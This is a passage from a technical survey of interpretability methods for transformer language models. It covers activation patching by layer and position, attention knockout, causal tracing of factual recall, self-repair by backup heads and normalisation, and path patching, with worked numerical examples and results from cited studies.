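| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers, names and descriptions | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Patching clean activations into the markers has almost no effect before layer 13, because the markers read the swapped names again in layers 13 to 16. Patching the names works until layer 15 and then quickly loses its effect, because by then the markers have read the swapped names. On 160 further questions from two other subject areas, the shift happens at the same layer but is less sharp. Between layers 15 and 16, the effect of patching the markers rises from 0.14 to 0.70, while the effect of patching the names falls from 0.86 to 0.66.

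These shares overlap, unlike the two halves in the example. After layer 16, patching the markers alone restores 0.90, and patching the names alone restores 0.56. Together these add up to far more than the 1.00 restored by patching markers, names and descriptions at once, even though patching the descriptions alone restores nothing. The name scores are probably a little too low, because a name could be patched only if it had the same number of tokens in both runs, as 86% of them did. Laya's tokens can attend forwards as well as backwards, unlike a chat model's, and all the questions were synthetic. But the early marker patch fails for a reason that applies to any transformer.

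Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, ran into the same limit with an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had to answer a question in one word while obeying an instruction not to use the most natural answer. For 250 prompts, Rana copied the residual stream at the position where the answer begins from a run without the instruction into a run with the instruction, one layer at a time. Patching any of layers 0 to 17 changed the probability of the forbidden word by less than 0.01. Rana correctly concludes in the results section that later layers can still read the instruction at other positions. In the introduction, Rana shortens this to early layers having "no effect", which is true only for the patched position.

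Where the model had obeyed the instruction, the effect reached +0.24 at layer 26 and +0.38 at layer 27. Layer 27 is the last layer, so patching it reproduces the answer of the run without the instruction, and +0.38 is the average difference between the two runs. The steep rise after layer 25, where the effect was still at most +0.07, is more informative about the model. The first version of the paper also contained an error that is easy to make in such experiments. Models often cache the keys and values of earlier tokens to save time, and Rana's patches reused a cached state that previous patches had altered. The corrected version computes every patched run from scratch.

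The layer after which a patch comes too late differs between models. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how models assemble a word that the tokenizer has split into pieces. They patched the stream at the first piece and recorded the layer from which this stopped working. In models with rotary position embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens, the first piece was no longer essential after layer 1 or 2. In models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, it remained essential through layers 5 to 8. The limit can be much later when the information concerns a whole concept. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), a study of multilingual models in which the patch replaces one concept with another, reports that patching works up to about layer 14 and is unreliable after that.

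### Small shares at many positions

Busigin and Pinter studied what the middle pieces of a word do by using pairs of words that differ only in their first piece. Llama-2-7B reassembled one word of each pair well and the other badly. They measured reassembly by the cosine similarity, in layer 30 of 32, between the residual stream at the word's last piece and the residual stream for the same word as a single token. Then they noised the middle pieces of the well-reassembled word with activations from the other word. The middle pieces are the same in both words, so any damage must come from changing the information they had received from the first piece.

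Each middle piece mattered in only two or three layers, and this window moved about one layer deeper with each position. Noising all the middle pieces together lowered the similarity by up to 9% for three-piece words and up to 21% for five-piece words. The joint drop was 1.4 times the sum of the separate drops for four-piece words and 1.6 times for five-piece words. If the factor of 1.6 applies at the peak, noising just one of the three middle pieces of a five-piece word would lower the similarity by only about 4% on average. Researchers who patched one position at a time could easily dismiss all three effects as random variation.

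Busigin and Pinter take the excess as a sign of partial redundancy, meaning that when one middle piece is lost, the intact ones make up for some of the loss. That fits the numbers, but cosine similarity is nonlinear, which could by itself produce part of the excess.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared patches at the last token with patches at all 34 positions. Patching attention in layer 18 had no visible effect at the last token, but its effect was among the strongest of any attention layer when they patched all positions together. The MLPs of layers 8 to 11 also showed a visible effect only in the second experiment. The researchers attributed this to contributions at several positions, each too small to notice. The comparison alone would also fit one large effect at a single earlier position, so the cell-by-cell maps are needed to distinguish the two explanations.

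The number of runs needed to test every combination of positions grows quickly. With 34 positions and 36 layers, patching each position separately at each layer takes 1,224 runs for each pair of prompts, and patching every pair of positions at each layer takes 20,196. In practice, researchers patch groups of tokens that share a role, as Khan and colleagues did with markers and names.

### Patches that make attention read elsewhere

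A patch to the residual stream at one position changes the key and value that later heads compute there, as well as the query that position uses to read from others. A head's attention weights sum to one, so if the changed key or query raises the weight on one position, the total weight on the others falls. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between positions A and B. If a patch at A makes A's key match the query better and raises A's weight to 0.9, B's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The head's output then loses most of B's contribution, although B itself has not changed.

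He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, observed this kind of effect in Qwen3-8B when the model had to repeat a name from the prompt, as in "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?" They stopped every other position except the answer position from attending to the name. In two of five prompt templates, the model then often gave a wrong name or none at all, and the answer position paid much less attention to the name. When the experimenters reset its attention weights to their earlier values, almost all outputs referred to the right person again. In these templates, the surrounding words had mainly helped the answer position find the name. A researcher who only noised those words and saw the answer fail might conclude that they contained the name.

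The opposite error occurs when the clean information is in place but the corrupted run does not attend to it. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, designed their patch to avoid this. Their number sequences repeat an earlier series of differences, so the model has to find the right difference and add it to the last number. The corrupted sequence is the number 100 repeated, so nothing in it directs the last token's attention to a particular position. They therefore copied the last token's query from the clean run along with the residual stream at one earlier position. Patches from layer 14 onwards had a clear effect at the token that holds the needed difference. Because the copied query supplies the result of the search, the experiment tests only whether the model can use the difference once its attention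 is directed to the right position.

In another experiment, they swapped the keys of two positions and left the values in place. The model's probability moved towards the answer that the wrong difference would give, but the correct answer remained more likely. Patching keys, queries and values separately is the most direct way to find out which of them matters. Busigin and Pinter did this for two-piece words and found that nearly all of the effect passed through the values at the first piece, so redirected attention was not a concern there.

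### Patching more positions or more layers

If a patch misses other copies of the information, the experimenter can patch those too. A span can cover all the tokens of a name, and a patch at all positions covers everything in a layer. However, a wider patch gives less information about location. Patching the whole residual stream at every position in a layer is uninformative, because the rest of the run must then be identical to the clean run. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) replaced the full stream of a model for tabular data and recovered about 100% of the prediction at every layer. This is consistent with a highly distributed representation, as they say, but a model that kept everything at one position would give the same result.

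Patching one component's output at all positions avoids this, because the residual stream from earlier layers stays corrupted. Layer 0 is an exception. Rios-Sialer and colleagues got very high scores there and excluded them, since replacing layer 0's output at every position is largely the same as replacing the words of the prompt.

Wide patches also require the positions in the two prompts to correspond. Rios-Sialer and colleagues wrote all their prompts to be 34 tokens long. Rana's prompts with and without the instruction differ in length, so the words of the instruction have no counterpart in the other prompt. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of models that take speech as input, found that patching all positions could move the output in the opposite direction from patching the answer position. Since a complete and well-aligned replacement reproduces the source run, either the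 positions did not correspond or the source run did not favor the expected answer.

Another remedy is to patch a position in one layer and in all later layers, so that nothing can overwrite the clean information. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) did this at the last token of a word, in every layer, to make a model define a different concept. *RomanLens* (2025) and Chowdhury and colleagues used the same method but varied the starting layer. This solves the problem of patching too early, but it doesn't show when the information arrived. If a position receives a signal only in layer 10, a patch that starts in layer 2 still supplies it, so the map shows an effect eight layers too early. The method is useless at the end position, because the patch always includes the final stream, from which the model computes its answer. In the invented model, the end position would score 1 in every row.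 Chowdhury and colleagues left the streams of the last two tokens out of their patch and replaced only the last token's query.

### Blocking attention between positions

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout, which cuts the connection between token positions instead of replacing their states. It sets the attention score between a chosen query position and a chosen key position to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of several neighbouring layers. The attention weight becomes zero, so the query position can no longer read from the key position in those layers. Geva and colleagues describe this as testing where information propagates, whereas patching tests where it is located.

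One experiment used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and blocked the last position from reading the subject, here "Beats Music". Each block covered nine of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL and five of the 28 in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. The last position therefore takes in the relation ("is owned by") first and the subject afterwards.

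For Laya, knockout confirmed the patching results. With the names swapped, the model followed the name in 66.9% of 320 questions. When Khan and colleagues blocked the markers from reading their own names in layers 14 to 17, that share fell to 16.2%, while accuracy on the original questions stayed at 90%. Blocking the same connections in earlier layers had much less effect, so the model doesn't need those earlier reads to make this error. Khan and colleagues had predicted that the markers would read the names in the first third of the network.

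A narrow window of layers can miss a read that the model repeats at another layer. Layer 16, the strongest single layer, lowered the rate by 41.2 points, while the four layers together lowered it by 50.7. Widening the window captures the repeated reads, but the result no longer shows which layer performed them.

Knockout also tests only the direct connection. If another token has copied the information earlier, the last position can still read it from that token. Khan and colleagues tested one such indirect route by blocking the connections between names and descriptions in all 28 layers. The rate changed by about five points, so the names are unlikely to have reached the markers through the descriptions.

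Blocking a connection before the softmax increases the weights on all the others. If a head's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the experimenter blocks the first position, the softmax raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. The head then reads 2.5 times as much from them, and a drop in performance may come from this increase. He and colleagues instead set the weight to zero after the softmax, which keeps the other weights at 0.3 and 0.1 but makes the head's total output smaller. Neither method prevents changes further on, such as the one they found when cutting one connection weakened the attention of later positions to the same name.

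### Causal tracing and the location of facts

The best-known use of maps by layer and position is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They used it to investigate where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject. They then restored the clean stream at one layer and position and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. One group of effective sites was, as expected, at the last token of the prompt in the final layers. The other was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the stream after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points.

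That is slightly less than half of the loss. The other subject tokens remain noisy during such a patch, and later heads can still read them, so patching a single position may not recover the whole loss even if that position is the most important one.

Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that tracing such components in practice means restoring several neighbouring layers together, for example ten, so neither figure measures the effect of a single site.

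Meng and colleagues also tested which components a restored stream acts through. They recorded the MLP outputs at the last subject token in the corrupted run, then repeated the tracing with those outputs held at the recorded values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers now had no effect, whereas restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. The effect of restoring the early states had depended on further processing by the middle MLPs. Freezing the attention outputs in the same way produced no such change. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts while the model processes the last subject token, and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

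Later work confirmed parts of this account and revised others. Geva and colleagues agree that the last subject token is important and that MLPs enrich it, but they place the enrichment mainly in the early layers. In their account, attention heads in the upper layers do more than copy information. They extract the requested attribute, and often encode the link between subject and attribute in their own weights. Geva and colleagues observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions. They also found that the stream at the last subject token increasingly resembles words related to the subject through the layers. The tracing effect at that token therefore declines in the higher layers because a patch there comes too late to help, even though the information is still present.

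The frozen runs led to a disagreement about how much early attention matters. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found that early attention had a strong effect at the last subject token in GPT-J, but discounted it because tracing with frozen attention suggested that attention was not an important route. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) objects that freezing does not suppress attention enough. It blocked each component's output altogether and found that early attention mattered more than the MLPs at that token in models based on Qwen. Blocking also removes whatever the noisy and clean outputs have in common, which freezing keeps. Because the methods and models both differ, the newer result does not refute the older one for GPT-J, but it shows that the division of roles between attention and MLPs found in GPT-2 XL does not hold for all models.

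Meng and colleagues supported their account by editing the weights of one middle MLP, which changed the facts in the model's output. However, the success of such edits is weak evidence for where a fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that tracing effects explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance in how well edits worked. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing scores with editing success in two models that fill in masked words rather than writing from left to right. The correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in many layers with low tracing scores. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, an edit can succeed in a layer that the model did not use for that fact.

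## Later components that compensate for a patch

The unpatched copies described so far exist whether or not the experimenter patches anything. A patch can also change what later components write, and these changes may offset part of the damage. This offsetting, called self-repair, explains how a component can have a large direct effect on the output but a small total effect.

### The direct effect on the logits

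Let *z* be the residual stream at the last position after the final layer. It is the sum of the embedding and everything that heads and MLPs have written at that position. Before computing the logits, the model divides *z* by a scale factor σ that grows with the length of *z*. In RMSNorm, a common form of this normalisation, σ = ‖*z*‖ / √*d* for a stream with *d* dimensions. Let *w* be the fixed vector that turns the normalised stream into the logit difference. If *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on are the terms of the sum, then

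logit difference = (*z* · *w*) / σ = (*o*₁ · *w* + *o*₂ · *w* + …) / σ

McGrath and colleagues derive the direct effect from this sum. Replace one output *m* with *m*′, and keep σ and every other term at their clean values. The other terms cancel, which leaves

direct effect = ((*m*′ − *m*) · *w*) / σ

The sum contains only what components write at the last position, so an output at an earlier position has no direct effect. Its influence is counted in the term of whichever head carries it to the last position.

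If later components are free to change, their terms change too, and so may σ:

total effect = direct effect + changes in later components' terms + effect of the change in σ

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

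Holding σ fixed simplifies the calculation but gives only an approximation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared this approximation with the true direct effect for every head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 stretches of text. On average, the error was about half the size of the true effect. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the two agreed exactly.

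### A backup and an eraser

Suppose the output is *a* + *c*, where *a* is an early component and *c* a later one that acts as a backup:

*c* = 0.7 × max(0, *x* − *a*)

The signal *x* comes from the prompt and bypasses *a*. In the clean run, *x* = 1 and *a* = 1, so *c* = 0 and the output is 1. Setting *a* to 0 has a direct effect of −1 on the output. But *c* rises to 0.7, so the output falls only to 0.7 and the total effect is −0.3.

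Erasure can produce the same three numbers. In erasure, a later component cancels part of whatever the earlier one wrote, for example *c* = −0.7 × *a*. Removing *a* also removes the cancellation, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

| | Backup | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| After removing *a* | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Direct effect of *a* | −1 | −1 |
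| Change in *c* | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Total effect of *a* | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total effect of removing *c* alone | 0 | +0.7 |

Both cases count as self-repair. The total effect understates *a*'s role in the backup case, where *a* supplied the entire clean output, while the direct effect overstates it in the erasure case, where *a* never added more than 0.3 to the output. An experimenter can distinguish the cases by checking what *c* writes in the clean run or by removing *c* alone.

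Comparing noising with denoising also helps distinguish a backup from an eraser. If the corrupted prompt sets both *x* and *a* to 0, the four runs give an interaction of −0.7 for the backup and zero for the eraser. The large negative interactions of Name Mover Heads 9.9 and 9.6 therefore suggest that these heads have backups, although an eraser that responded nonlinearly could also produce an interaction.

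### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in 2022 while checking whether they had missed any Name Mover Heads. They removed the three known Name Mover Heads at once, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the logits and found that the eight Backup Name Mover Heads had taken over. Before the removal, two of these eight copied both names about equally and two others favoured "John", the wrong answer.

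Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal of the Name Mover Heads on their own prompts. The logit difference fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether the output depended on this rise, they also held the backup heads at their clean outputs after the removal. The logit difference fell by another 0.57, about half of the 1.11 that the backup heads had added, which suggests that other components partly compensate when the backup heads cannot.

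The backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they were not completely dormant. Their response grew step by step as Gong and colleagues removed more of the Name Mover Heads. It also depended on which heads were missing, because removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not single out the same backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation in a vision model that is only partly a transformer similarly depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

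### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla

In 2023 McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt they replaced the output of one layer's attention or MLP at the last position, using activations from 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although they had expected it to be at least as large because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

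Two changes explained the difference. After one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. In one example, removing layer 18 caused layer 20 to take over part of its role. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs that normally lower the score of the preferred answer also lowered it less, an effect called anti-erasure.

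McGrath and colleagues measured the compensation by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and regressing the sum on the direct effect of the removed layer. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The variance explained measures how predictable the compensation was, while the slope gives the share restored, which was about 70% in the middle layers and below 100% in every layer after 13. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLPs that erased less, so the 92% is poor evidence that attention layers take over from one another.

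The relation did not hold in the early or last layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they act through later layers. The last layers had only direct effects, because few components came after them to respond.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a large change to the model, and factual prompts cover only a narrow range of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024) therefore removed one head at a time on ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens and ran similar tests on other models, including Llama-7B. Removing many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair on average, though the repair was usually incomplete.

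Compensation varies widely around these averages. Later components may restore almost none of a head's lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case removing the head improves the prediction. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, these effects hardly correlate with the change in the logit when the head is removed.

Part of the repair came from a few MLP neurons in the final layer. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most for one head restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Most of these neurons were erasers that became less active, and they differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Ranking neurons by how much they repair selects the largest positive changes, but many smaller changes in other neurons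 cancelled out.

### Repair through normalisation

Some self-repair occurs even when no later head or MLP changes. Suppose a patch changes only the final stream, and σ becomes σ′. The new logit is the old logit plus the direct effect, both rescaled by σ/σ′. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × old logit + (σ/σ′) × direct effect

A head that supports the prediction often writes in a similar direction to the rest of the stream. Removing such a head reduces the stream's norm, so σ′ is smaller than σ and the normalisation amplifies what remains. For example, if the original logit is 10, the direct effect of removing the head is −0.5 and σ/σ′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than a third of the direct loss.

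The offset is smaller for a logit difference because the first term multiplies the difference instead of the full logit. With GPT-2 small's average difference of 3.56 and the same ratio, the change would be 0.07 − 0.51 = −0.44.

In many layers, normalisation offset an average of around 30% of each head's direct effect on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. They had to cap the share offset on each token between 0 and 100%, because the uncapped shares were too extreme to average.

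The replacement value also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, inserting an activation from other text lowered the scale factor on 91% of these tokens, and inserting zeros lowered it on all of them. Zeroing the output of another head, in the last layer, could raise the logit of the right token even though the head had been supporting that token. Patching with real activations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

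Normalisation does not explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues held the scale factors at their clean values, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while other heads lost most of theirs.

### Measurements in larger and newer models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zeroed heads that copy the right name in the indirect object task. They split the resulting repair into the change in copy-suppression heads (which lower the score of a name that the model is about to predict), the change in all other components, and the change due to normalisation. When they zeroed the ten strongest copying heads in GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

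They also compared six Pythia models trained on the same data. They matched the models by direct loss rather than by number of heads, because the ten strongest heads contribute different amounts in each model. With a direct loss of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model recovered completely, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38 logits.

In a second experiment, with direct losses of about 0.8, they held the responding components at their clean outputs. The table gives the resulting fall in the logit difference, where a negative number is a rise:

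| Pythia model | Direct loss | Fall with all components free | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Backup heads help at every model size. At 12 billion parameters, holding them at their clean outputs increases the damage by 0.30, twice as much as at 410 million. But the suppression heads contribute less in larger models because there is less suppression to release. They lower the clean logit difference by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest. The net response of the other attention heads shrinks too. At 410 million parameters it offsets about 80% of the loss that remains after the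 release of suppression, and at 12 billion only about 9%. Some heads' responses may partly cancel each other out in the larger models, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

The decline with size is clear for this task and this family of models, and Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in the OPT models, but it is not a general law. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads from several models caused the smallest losses in two of the larger ones. GPT-2 medium lost 4.7% of its ability to continue repeated text, and GPT-2 large lost 3.6%. But larger models have more heads, and some of the remaining heads may already have been doing the same work. This redundancy can make the total effect small even if no later component changes.

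### Whether the compensation is a reaction

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating connection is already active in the intact model, although the term "self-repair" suggests that a later component detects the damage and switches on. They asked Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps from their values on a true statement to their values on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured what later neurons and other small components contributed at each step.

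The components' contributions followed roughly straight lines, rather than staying flat at first and then rising, as expected of components that switch on. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these moved in the opposite direction to the patched neurons. That share is not representative, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected components with weights linked to words like "true" and "false". On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed such a line, all with a negative slope.

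These results are good evidence against a hidden switch, but they don't show that every backup is an eraser. In the worked example, the backup also follows a straight line as *a* falls from 1 to 0, with the same slope as the eraser, but the two write different things when nothing is missing. A negative slope therefore does not show that a component opposes the answer in the clean run. The backup heads that Gong and colleagues measured supported the answer in that run.

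The experiment also explains why the choice of corrupted prompt changes the amount of compensation. Replacing a neuron's output with its value from a false statement removes the evidence for "true" and also inserts evidence for "false". An eraser that cancels 70% of what the neuron writes then pushes towards "true". In a noising experiment this can look like a backup taking over, although the eraser is still cancelling the same share of the neuron's output. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in these tests. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 30%, since a swap doesn't necessarily shorten the stream and the verdict is a difference between logits.

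### Proposed causes

Wang and colleagues suggested that self-repair is caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so could reward a model for having backups. McGrath and colleagues refuted this as a general explanation, because their Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensated. Dropout may still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself might occasionally break components and so act as a "natural dropout", but they did not test this.

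Rushing and Nanda prefer the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer reduces the error remaining in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. If an early head fails to do a task, the signal that the task needs doing is still in the stream, and a later head with the same ability can act on it. In support of this, the backup heads also copy names on ordinary text, and they start copying on the indirect object task when they receive the stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read. Adding some heads' own output to their input also makes them write less towards the answer. The hypothesis fits less well with specialised heads that have no obvious substitute, such as the S-Inhibition Heads.

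Gupta and colleagues propose a related reason for the suppression in small models, which is that later heads may be correcting an overshoot. In the four smaller Pythia models, the logit difference rises above its final value in the middle of the network and then falls. The overshoot and the suppression broadly developed together during training, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't establish it.

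Training data may also affect compensation. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trained identical small transformers on two kinds of artificial sequences. In one kind, a hidden variable linked all the segments of a sequence, so several parts of the text gave evidence about the same thing. The other kind had similar surface statistics but no such variable. Only the models trained on the first kind compensated for the loss of single heads. Larger models showed the same contrast. One trained on an artificial grammar compensated even more than OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural text, while one trained on simple word sequences did not compensate.

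This is the only one of these explanations that researchers have tested by changing how a model is trained. However, the theory behind it implies that removing one of two redundant units should not lower the expected score of the correct token at all, whereas the repair in real models is usually partial.

### Which number measures importance

The total effect is the relevant number for a practical change to the model. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten copying heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Someone who wants to compress the model cares about the 0.54, but that number would mislead someone who wants to know how the intact model produces its answer.

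The direct effect can also misstate a component's importance. It is zero for the Duplicate Token Heads, which are necessary for the task, and too high for a component whose output a later component always erases. Rushing and Nanda admit that the "true effect" of a fully repaired component is unclear. McGrath and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that does the work or the layers that would replace it.

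Rushing and Nanda argue that repair matters less for finding circuits, where researchers only need to decide whether a component belongs. A few components are usually far more important than the rest, so they should stand out even if repair hides part of their effect. This argument is reasonable for partial repair on varied text, but it fails on the indirect object task, where noising ranks the strongest Name Mover Head 12th and gives the effect of another Name Mover Head the wrong sign.

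The most informative report gives the direct effect, the total effect and the changes in later components separately. Readers can then see whether a small total effect comes from a component that writes little or from one that later components compensate for. Removing the suspected backups in the same run can confirm compensation. The direct and total effects are sometimes close. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning in people and language models, found that direct logit attribution and removal gave closely matching estimates for individual heads on its prompts.

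## Path patching step by step

Path patching identifies the later components through which a component acts, which can't be determined from its total or direct effect alone. The method replaces the component's activation only in the input to one chosen later component. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to find the indirect object identification circuit.

### Four runs for one path

A path starts at a sender, here an attention head, and ends at a receiver. The receiver is the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the final residual stream from which the model computes the logits. For each pair of prompts, the experimenter makes four runs:

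1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store every activation.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output from run 1. Freeze all other heads, which means overwriting their outputs with those from run 2, but recompute the MLPs and normalisation steps. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and recompute everything after it. The change in logit difference from run 2 is the effect of the path.

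Run 3 determines how much of the corruption reaches the receiver, and run 4 determines how much that affects the model's output. Without freezing, the sender's corrupted output would also change the heads between sender and receiver, and their changes would reach the receiver too. If the receiver is the final stream, run 4 is unnecessary because run 3 already gives the logits.

Freezing the other heads also keeps the path at one token position, since only attention moves information between positions. The sender must therefore write at the position where the receiver reads. For example, the Name Mover Heads compute their queries at the last token, so only heads that write at the last token can affect those queries along such a path.

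In run 4, every head after the receiver can change, so the score of a path into an intermediate head can still include compensation by backup heads. This doesn't apply to a path to the logits, because no heads come after them.

If there are several receivers, the algorithm records each one's input with the others frozen, so the recorded inputs leave out any change that one receiver would pass on to another. Wang and colleagues therefore returned to ordinary activation patching when they studied the joint output of a group of heads.

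### Routes through MLPs count as direct

In this procedure, a "direct" path from sender to receiver can run through any number of MLPs. Suppose that a sender writes 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A later MLP and a later head each add a copy of this number to the stream, so the receiver's input is 3 in the clean run. What happens when the sender is corrupted depends on which components the experimenter freezes:

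| Frozen components | Receiver's input | Change |
|---|---|---|
| other heads and MLPs | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 |
| other heads only | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | −2 |
| none | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | −3 |

Wang and colleagues used the version in the middle row, which measures how much the sender influences the receiver through paths that avoid other heads. The version in the top row also freezes the MLPs, so it measures how much the receiver depends on the sender's own output. This version doesn't need run 3 because the residual stream is a sum, so the experimenter can take the receiver's clean input, subtract the sender's clean output and add the sender's corrupted output. *HydraHead* (2026) describes path patching in this narrower form, as replacing only what one head sends to another in an otherwise clean run.

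The choice matters even in the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they removed any one MLP other than the first layer's, but could not do it when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer. These MLPs therefore do something necessary that the published circuit, which consists only of attention heads, does not describe. A strong "direct" path between two of the circuit's heads may include some of that work.

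For paths to the logits, freezing the MLPs and the final scale factor gives the direct effect as McGrath and colleagues define it. Wang and colleagues recomputed both, so their scores include some self-repair by the MLPs and normalisation.

### A separate input for every path

The four-run procedure handles one sender and one step. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of complete paths from input to output. They explain the method with a network of two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each with a skip connection:

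*A*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

*G*(*x*) = *f*₁(*A*(*x*)) + *A*(*x*)

Both *f*₁ and the output use *A*, so overwriting *A* changes what both of them receive. To separate the paths, the experimenter copies every node that feeds more than one other node, together with everything before it, until each copy feeds only one. There is then one copy of the input for each path:

*G*(*x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

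If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. To noise one path, the experimenter sets that path's copy to the corrupted input and leaves the others clean.

As an example, let *f*₀(*x*) = 2*x* and *f*₁(*z*) = *z*², with 1 as the clean input and 0 as the corrupted one. In the clean run *A* is 3 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. In the corrupted run everything is 0. Noising the paths one at a time gives:

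| Noised path | Output | Effect (fall from 12) |
|---|---|---|
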